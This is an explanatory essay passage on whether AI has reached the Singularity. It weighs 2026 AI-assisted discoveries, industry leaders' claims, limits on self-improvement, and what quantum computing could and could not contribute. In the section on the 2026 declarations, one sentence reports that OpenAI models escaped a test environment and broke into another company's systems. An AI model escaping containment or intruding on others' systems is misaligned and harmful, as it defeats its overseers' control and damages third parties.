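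A faster way to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers, might speed up AI, because neural networks spend most of their computing time on this operation. In October OpenAI published an AI-generated method that multiplies two very large n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 steps, compared with about n^3 for the ordinary method. For n = 10,000, that reduces the number of steps from about 10^12 to 10^9. In November OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better. Andreas Maier describes both results in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

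However, the exponent leaves out a constant factor. If the new method needed 1,000 times as many operations for each of its basic steps, it would save nothing at that size. Earlier record-breaking methods had constant factors so large that nobody used them in practice. This discovery could feed back into AI, but the exponent alone doesn't show that it will.

*A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a project in which OpenAI's GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 experiments for a robotic laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks. Over six rounds, the cost of making a fluorescent protein fell to $422 a gram, compared with $698 in earlier work by human scientists. People chose the problem, decided what GPT-5 should try to minimize and limited what it could vary. They also improved two of the materials just before the largest gain, so they deserve some of the credit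 for it.

Diario TI's *Claude dirige campañas de diseño proteico con herramientas abiertas* describes a later project in which Claude had more freedom. Claude designed small proteins intended to attach to 15 target molecules. People selected the targets, wrote the protocol and ordered the laboratory tests, but did not intervene in individual design decisions. Of 1,320 designs, 354 showed signs of binding, including at least one for each of 14 targets. No human team attempted the same task with the same tools, so it is hard to judge how good this result is. Binding is also only an early step towards a drug.

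Improvements to training code feed back into AI development most directly. Shivam describes an internal Anthropic test in which a model tries to make the code for training AI run faster. Claude Mythos Preview sped the code up by an average of about 52 times, compared with about four times for a skilled human. Anthropic set the task, and the result does not mean that the company can train its models 52 times faster. In the AI safety project for which people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, Claude agents closed 97 per cent of a gap in performance, while two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week.

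| Result | Could it help build better AI? | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Not directly | Guided the approach |
| Faster matrix multiplication | Yes, if it works well at practical sizes | Re-proved the result |
| Cheaper fluorescent protein | No | Chose the goal and limits, and improved materials |
| Proteins that bind to targets | No | Chose the targets and wrote the protocol |
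| Faster training code | Yes | Set the test |

Counting great discoveries would be a poor way to tell whether an intelligence explosion had begun, because the most famous result in the table has the least direct connection to self-improvement. Faster training code is more directly connected, but it is hardly known outside the industry.

### The declarations of 2026

Altman had made a similar claim in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, where he wrote that we were "past the event horizon" (Fortune, 2025). He called AI's help with AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", but distinguished it from AI updating its own code autonomously. He expected the transformation to be gradual and each new ability to soon seem routine.

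On 25 July 2026, Sam Altman went further, saying on the Relentless podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity" and "this is the moment" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). He spoke days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems.

If Altman still meant the gradual transformation he described in his essay, the evidence supports him fairly well. AI is changing how its developers work, and it has probably sped up progress at Anthropic. But the Singularity in this sense requires neither superintelligence nor the end of human research. Zahn's report of the same remark uses a definition that requires the technology to be able to improve itself. AI can do that with people's help, but nothing published by late 2026 shows that it can do so without them.

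Musk had written "We are in the Singularity" on X three days before, in response to a post about recent advances. He didn't say what he meant by it, so there is no definition to test the claim against. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said more cautiously in May that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". Shivam reports that Hassabis regarded current AI agents as a dress rehearsal. Hassabis therefore places the Singularity in the future, although "foothills" suggests a gradual approach rather than a sudden break.

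Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said he did not believe the threshold had been met and doubted that Altman believed it either. He pointed to Altman's forecast that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Russell was assuming that the Singularity requires AI to take over AI research, which cannot have happened if Altman was still predicting that AI would do part of it.

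Yampolskiy's position is also close to the view that automated invention is the Singularity, although he warns that rapid progress alone is not enough. He told Popular Science that when machines do the science and engineering, progress becomes too fast for people to follow. This definition covers both who does the research and whether people can follow it. He already sees people failing to keep up, on a small scale, in his own field, where experts no longer know the state of the art. But experts can also fall behind when humans write more papers than they can read, so falling behind alone is weak evidence that machines have taken over the research.

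James Barrat, an author who has long warned about AI, was the only person quoted in Shivam's survey of reactions who agreed with Altman. His reason was that AI had already "slipped from our control". That treats the Singularity as a loss of control rather than as invention by AI, and either could happen without the other.

### Can today's AI improve itself?

In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter give a more detailed reason to reject Altman's claim. They attribute to Vinge a definition that requires machine intelligence both to exceed human intelligence and to begin improving itself. This is stricter than the definition in Vinge's essay, which required only superhuman minds.

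Their main argument is that a language model cannot learn while it is running. Its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, stay fixed after training. The model can write training data or improve the software around it, but making the model itself more intelligent requires another training run, which people start.

Bostrom said that current systems show only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. They lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience.

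Fixed weights are a limitation, but they don't rule out an intelligence explosion. Good imagined a machine that designs a better machine, not one that rewrites itself. Claude could help to train a successor without changing its own weights, and that successor could help to train the next model, so the series would improve even though each model's weights stayed fixed. It matters much more that people still start and direct each round, although a person could go on starting training runs after machines had taken over the invention of AI.

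Riemer and Peter also object to the idea that AI could "surpass" human intelligence. AI is far better than people at some tasks and very bad at others that any child can do, and they argue that there is no single scale on which to compare the two. If they are right, nobody can say whether machine intelligence as a whole has exceeded ours. The objection is therefore more of a problem for definitions that depend on such a comparison than for Altman in particular. Someone who defines the Singularity by automated invention can avoid the objection by asking only whether machines can do the research.

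The psychologist Gary Marcus thinks the Singularity has not happened under any definition. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* quotes him as writing that "no matter how you slice it, we just are not actually there yet". That goes slightly too far, because a definition as loose as the one in Altman's essay is easy to meet. It is more useful to ask whether a definition that loose describes anything that should be called the Singularity.

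### A moment or a period

Altman called the Singularity "the moment" but also described a gradual change. Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts Altman's view too sharply with Kurzweil's, describing Kurzweil's Singularity as an unmistakable break. In 2005, Kurzweil also called the Singularity a period, and his growth curves have no break. The two men differ more about how much must have changed. Kurzweil expects human life to be transformed beyond recognition, whereas Altman thinks the process can begin while daily life still looks normal.

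People can live through a period without being able to identify it. A mill owner in Manchester in 1790 could count the cloth the new machines made, but he couldn't have known that industrial output would keep growing for two centuries. If growth had stopped in 1800, historians might remember a boom in textiles instead of an Industrial Revolution. Whether 2026 belongs to the Singularity may similarly depend on what happens afterwards.

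Bostrom's comparison with a black hole makes this point more precisely. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he says that someone falling in glides over the event horizon and is cut off forever from the rest of the universe, yet "everything still seems the same as before". The traveller reaches the singularity only later. On this comparison, Altman's 2025 phrase meant that the Singularity had become unavoidable, not that we were already in it.

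A traveller also can't detect the horizon by looking around, because its position depends on whether light could ever escape in the future. The same would be true of a point of no return in AI. If governments halted AI research in 2028, that would show that nobody had crossed the point in 2026, however fast progress had been that year. Some people in the industry clearly think stopping is still possible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in September, and more than 1,100 researchers at leading companies asked governments to prepare ways of slowing it. They might be wrong, but nobody could prove that with a measurement made in 2026.

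Automated invention is easier to recognize than a point of no return, at least for people who work where it happens. A company can see whether its researchers still make decisions that the work depends on, while the public has to rely on what the company discloses. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could still argue that 2026 brought a single jump and no lasting change of pace. That argument fails once unreleased models are included. If AI took over AI research, a few thousand employees might therefore know months before everyone else.

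### Which thresholds the evidence meets

AI is clearly already assisting with research and development. It writes most of the code at two leading companies, makes original contributions to mathematics, and designs experiments efficiently once people have set the problem. The prosaic version of recursive self-improvement has probably also begun at Anthropic, where AI appears to have sped up the development of better AI.

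Nobody has shown that AI can invent without human researchers. People took part in every discovery described here, usually by choosing the problem, and McCandlish summarizes METR's findings as showing that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. A rough estimate from METR's figures is that removing the AI would slow Anthropic's progress by 40 per cent, from a pace of 2 to 1.2. Removing the people would probably slow it much more, in which case the company hasn't reached what Cotra calls parity. It might already have reached adequacy, the point where AI alone could make some progress, but no company has published an experiment that tests this.

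It is still disputed whether the speed-up compounds. One year of faster progress at one company could come from either a loop that keeps accelerating or a single large gain from better tools, and Google DeepMind's index showed no speed-up. The 2027 scores should be more informative. If Anthropic's models improve faster again that year, and neither faster growth in computing power nor a new human invention explains it, a single gain will be a much less likely explanation.

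## Whether quantum computing matters

The AI behind the discoveries of 2026 ran on ordinary chips. Quantum computers still come up in many discussions of the Singularity, usually as the hardware that will take over when ordinary chips stop improving. A shortage of computing power can slow AI research, so a machine that ended it would matter a great deal. But quantum computers are good at far fewer kinds of tasks than their reputation suggests.

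### What a quantum computer does

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1 called a superposition. Two numbers known as amplitudes describe the combination. Measuring a qubit always gives 0 or 1, and the probability of each result is the square of the size of its amplitude. With amplitudes of 0.6 for 0 and 0.8 for 1, the result is 0 in 36 per cent of cases and 1 in 64 per cent. Measurement destroys the superposition, so nobody can learn more about it by measuring the same qubit again.

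A group of n qubits has 2^n amplitudes, one for every possible string of n bits. For 50 qubits that is about 10^15, and a single operation can change all of them. People often describe this as trying every answer at once, but measuring the qubits gives only 50 bits, and if all the amplitudes are equal, those bits are a random guess.

A quantum algorithm uses interference to do better than guessing. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel. The algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel while those of right answers grow.

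Lov Grover's 1996 search algorithm does this in a simple way. Suppose one of four boxes contains a prize, and the computer has a test that recognizes the right box. Two qubits are enough to label the boxes.

| Amplitudes | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 (prize) | Box 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After the test changes the sign of the right box | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
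| After each amplitude moves to the other side of the average | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the second row the average is 0.25. The amplitudes of 0.5 are 0.25 above it, so they move to 0.25 below it, which is 0. The amplitude of −0.5 is 0.75 below the average, so it moves to 0.75 above it, which is 1. After one use of the test, a measurement is now certain to find box 3. Someone opening the boxes one by one might need three tries.

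### Searching and factoring

With more boxes, the computer has to repeat these steps. For N possibilities it needs about

(π/4) × √N

repetitions. For a trillion possibilities that is about 785,000, whereas an ordinary computer needs half a trillion tries on average. This is called a quadratic speed-up, because the quantum computer needs roughly the square root of the usual number of steps.

The comparison leaves out error correction. Slight disturbances ruin a superposition, so engineers have to combine many unreliable qubits to make a reliable one. Forecasts often assume that each reliable qubit takes about 1,000 unreliable ones. Error correction also makes every step slower. Suppose an ordinary chip tests a billion possibilities a second, while each quantum step takes a thousandth of a second. The chip then finds the right one among the trillion possibilities in about 8 minutes on average,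 and the quantum computer takes about 13.

The quantum computer does better on larger problems. At the same speeds, it would search 10^18 possibilities in nine days, while the chip would take about 16 years. But a thousand chips could divide the search and finish in under six days. Dividing it among a thousand quantum computers would make it only about 32 times as fast, because the speedup grows with the square root of the number of machines.

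Quantum computers have a far greater advantage in factoring, which means finding the smaller numbers that multiply together to make a large one. Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm relies on the fact that the remainders of powers repeat. For example, dividing successive powers of 7 by 15 leaves remainders of 7, 4, 13, 1 and then 7 again, so the pattern repeats every four steps. Half of four is two, so 7 is raised to the power of two, which gives 49. Of the numbers on either side of 49, 48 shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50 shares the factor 5.

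For a number with hundreds of digits, the pattern takes far too long to repeat for an ordinary computer to find it this way. A quantum computer running Shor's algorithm can find it by interference. If the number has twice as many digits, the algorithm needs roughly eight times as many steps. The work for the best known ordinary methods grows much faster, and people usually describe Shor's algorithm as exponentially faster. But nobody has proved that a fast ordinary method is impossible.

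Shor's algorithm is fast because factoring contains a regular pattern that interference can reveal. Most problems have no known pattern of this kind. Mathematicians have proved that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better than Grover's on a search with no pattern at all.

### Penrose and the quantum brain

Quantum computing would be necessary for automated invention only if inventing required something that ordinary computers cannot do. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose has argued that human understanding does require this. Aaronson (2013), in *Penrose*, calls his arguments some of the most prominent to connect mathematics, computer science, physics and philosophy.

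Penrose starts from a theorem by Kurt Gödel about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a computer could follow. Any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. In outline, the argument is:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures everything a mathematician can work out.
2. If F is consistent, Gödel's theorem provides a statement that is true but that F cannot prove.
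3. The mathematician can see that the statement is true.
4. She can therefore do something that F cannot, so F does not capture her reasoning after all.

Penrose concludes that understanding is not computation and must depend on physics that no computer can reproduce. He looks for this physics in an undiscovered theory of how quantum superpositions end. In *Consciousness in the universe* (2014), Hameroff and Penrose propose that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny structures inside the brain's neurons.

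Even if Penrose is right, the quantum computers that companies are building would not be enough, because he needs physics that goes beyond what either quantum or ordinary computers can compute. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer by keeping track of all its amplitudes, so it could eventually work out anything a quantum computer can, although this might take longer than the age of the universe.

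The usual objection is to step 3. Gödel's statement is certain to be true only if F is consistent, so the mathematician must first know that F is consistent. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers points out that F might be as complex as the brain, and there is no reason to think people could tell whether such a system was consistent. Her reasoning might follow F exactly without her recognizing it. Chalmers thinks many arguments from Gödel's theorem fail at this point, though he finds Penrose more careful than most. Mathematicians also make mistakes, so the system that describes their reasoning might be inconsistent.

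It is also doubtful that the brain uses quantum computing. Kurzweil quotes the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calls the brain "a hot, wet place" and a poor environment for delicate quantum states. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) considers the microtubule theory "implausible" and assumes that models of high-level thought can ignore quantum effects.

In chapter 9 of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil replies that if the brain did use quantum computing, this would only prove that quantum computing is feasible. Nothing suggests that it is limited to living tissue, so engineers could build it into machines. He also calculates that if microtubules made neurons a thousand times more complex, computers would take only about nine years longer to match the brain. A factor of a billion would delay them by around 24 years.

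Those delays assume the accelerating growth in computing that Kurzweil predicted in 2005. Computing has since doubled every sixteen months, and at that pace the delays would be about 13 and 40 years. The calculation also does not answer Penrose's argument, because faster computers will not help if no computation can reproduce what the brain does. Kurzweil's better reply is that the brain is a physical object, so if it relies on undiscovered physics, a machine could in principle rely on the same physics.

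Penrose used mathematics as his main example of what machines cannot understand, yet AI on ordinary chips has now helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. He could still say that the AI didn't understand the proof, but automated invention doesn't need that kind of understanding as long as the machines' designs work.

Vinge wrote in 1993 that if Penrose's criticism was valid, "we might never see a Singularity". Aaronson notes in *Can computers become conscious?* that, ironically for people who worry about AI, research could go ahead at full speed if Penrose is right, because machines would not become capable enough to push humanity aside.

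### Why hardware alone would not invent anything

Even a large quantum computer would not bring about the Singularity by itself, because a person or an AI would still have to choose a problem, describe it precisely and find an algorithm in which the wrong answers cancel. Nobody knows such an algorithm for most of the problems inventors face.

A blind search through all possible computer programs for one that designs better AI would not avoid this difficulty, even with Grover's algorithm. Searching all 2^100 programs that are 100 bits long would take roughly 2^50 steps, about as many as an ordinary search of every 50-bit program. But a 100-bit program is only as long as about twelve characters of text. Each step would also need a test that recognizes a good designer of AI, and nobody has a quick one.

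### What quantum computers might speed up

The most natural use of a quantum computer is to simulate other quantum systems, including the electrons in molecules and materials. Fifty interacting particles with two states each have 2^50 amplitudes. Storing them at 16 bytes each would take about 18 million gigabytes, and each additional particle would double that. A quantum computer could represent the same system with 50 reliable qubits.

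Chemists rarely need an exact answer, and ordinary computers already give good approximations for many molecules. Quantum simulation would help most with materials whose electrons strongly affect one another, such as some superconductors. Someone would still have to make and test the material, so faster simulation would save much time only if it was accurate enough to rule out experiments that would fail.

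A self-improving loop in AI would benefit more directly from faster machine learning. Researchers have proved that quantum computers can have an enormous advantage on some rather special learning problems. *When Quantum Meets AI*, a survey from September 2026, describes one that Liu and colleagues constructed from the discrete logarithm problem, which Shor's methods can also solve. A quantum method can learn to sort the examples into two classes with high accuracy. If the discrete logarithm problem is as hard for ordinary computers as people believe, no fast ordinary method can do much better than guessing, however much data it has. The proof allows for the random variation from a limited number of measurements. Researchers don't yet know whether the advantage extends to real-world data.

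*Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (2026) goes further and proves that a small quantum computer can classify a huge amount of ordinary data by processing examples as they arrive instead of storing them. An ordinary computer would have to be exponentially larger to make equally good predictions. The quantum computer's size depends on the logarithm of the amount of data. If it grew as the square of that logarithm, a trillion records would require only four times as many qubits as a million.

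This result is important because it doesn't depend on a problem invented to suit quantum computers, or on any unproved assumption about which problems are hard. However, the advantage is mainly that the machine can be smaller, and AI companies already have data centres big enough to train their models. The proof also covers only classification and compressing data into fewer dimensions, which is a long way from training a large language model.

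Danaci and Krzywda (2026), in *Evidence of Quantum Machine Learning Advantage with Tens of Noisy Qubits*, consider much smaller machines. They compare two ways of learning from quantum states: processing the states on a quantum computer before measuring them, or measuring each state in a fixed way and analysing the results on an ordinary computer. In their simulations, the quantum approach was clearly better with just 30 to 40 qubits, even with realistic error rates. Matching it by measuring first would take months or even years. Danaci and Krzywda think existing types of hardware could demonstrate this advantage. The method would be most useful for learning about quantum systems, but most of the text and images that AI companies use are not quantum data.

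Quantum computers might also help with optimization, the search for the best arrangement of something. Google Research's *A new quantum toolkit for optimization* presents an algorithm that uses interference to turn certain optimization problems into decoding problems, for which good methods already exist. A large enough quantum computer could then find approximate solutions that no known method can reach on an ordinary computer. As with factoring, the problem has to have the right structure.

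Quantum computing could therefore speed up some kinds of invention, especially in chemistry and materials. There is much less reason to expect it to speed up the improvement of AI itself.

### What AI has invented for quantum computers

So far, AI has helped quantum computing more than the reverse. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that the findings came from an internal Claude research model. The main paper describes a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that Anthropic also released computer-checkable versions of the main claims.

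Lattice problems matter because Shor's algorithm threatens RSA, a widely used encryption system that depends on factoring being hard. Governments and companies are replacing such systems with ones meant to resist quantum computers. Two of the new American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes them efficient and which the new algorithm exploits.

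The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the algorithm's running time as n^O(log n), where n is the size of each structured part of the lattice and the number of parts is fixed. This running time, called quasi-polynomial, grows faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than an exponential. The table shows the difference, with all hidden constants set to 1.

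| n | n² | n^(log₂ n) | 2^n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^16 | 2^64 | 2^256 |
| 1,024 | 2^20 | 2^100 | 2^1,024 |
| 4,096 | 2^24 | 2^144 | 2^4,096 |

The real constants are enormous. Both standards use n = 256, and the review group found that the attack would need far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations against even their smallest versions. A hidden factor of 16 in the exponent would turn the table's 2^64 into 2^1,024. The standards also become more secure by adding parts while n stays at 256, whereas the new algorithm gains its advantage as n grows. Ryan (2026) therefore says in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithm does not break lattice cryptography.

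The result is still a real discovery. Anthropic said it lowered the company's long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). The review group expects improvements to the attack soon, but doesn't know whether they will make the standards easier to break. Its members also used AI models to optimize the attack and estimate the computing resources it requires.

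An AI running on ordinary chips found an algorithm for a quantum computer that nobody can yet build, which is striking for the question of who invents. AI might also bring such machines closer by reducing what they need to do. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* describes a paper of 23 November in which AI-assisted optimization made a theoretical quantum attack on RSA-2048, a common version of RSA, more efficient. If an attack needs fewer resources, a smaller quantum computer can carry it out.

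AI can help with error correction as well. In the simplest scheme, three qubits store one bit, with 000 for 0 and 111 for 1. Measuring the qubits directly would destroy a superposition, but the computer can check whether each pair of neighbours agrees. Both checks fail if the middle qubit flips, while only the first fails if the first qubit flips. Real schemes use many more qubits, and the checks themselves can go wrong, so working out which errors occurred becomes a pattern-recognition problem. Researchers have trained neural networks to identify the errors.

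But AI can also make quantum computers less necessary by improving ordinary algorithms. The review group mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that need no quantum computer. These attacks rely on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. Each such discovery reduces the advantage a quantum computer would have.

### Where Kurzweil and Bostrom place it

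In chapter 3 of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil discusses quantum computing last among the possible successors to the flat silicon chip. The best quantum computers at the time had about ten qubits, and he wondered whether each additional qubit would be exponentially harder to add, which would cancel the benefit. He concluded that even one with hundreds of qubits would be a "special-purpose device".

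Kurzweil overstated what a quantum computer could do. He wrote that one with a thousand qubits would test 2^1,000 possible solutions simultaneously. If the problem has no pattern to exploit, Grover's algorithm would still need more than 10^150 steps to find the right solution, far beyond any computer. This mistake doesn't affect his forecast of the Singularity in 2045, because he based that date on ordinary calculations per second. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, he said that AI could pass the Turing test without quantum computing (The New Atlantis, 2009).

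Another speaker at the summit suggested that ordinary AIs might learn to use quantum computing and create a second, better generation of AIs. In The New Atlantis's account, this might happen a few hours after the first Singularity and lead to another that even the first AIs could not understand. In this scenario, which is pure speculation, quantum computing follows the first Singularity rather than helping to cause it.

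Bostrom's 1998 paper mentions quantum computing only briefly, in a note on how computing power might keep growing. He says that in the longer term we have to consider molecular nanotechnology "and maybe quantum computing". Later writers have cited the paper as linking superintelligence to quantum technology, which overstates this tentative remark. His definition of superintelligence explicitly leaves open how it is built, and he lists digital computers, networks and cultured brain tissue as possibilities.

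The other definitions of the Singularity don't specify the hardware either. In the test case, the machines would still do the inventing if quantum computers replaced their chips. If the change made them much faster or more intelligent, the test case might begin to meet the definitions that require superhuman minds or explosive growth, but better ordinary chips could have the same effect.
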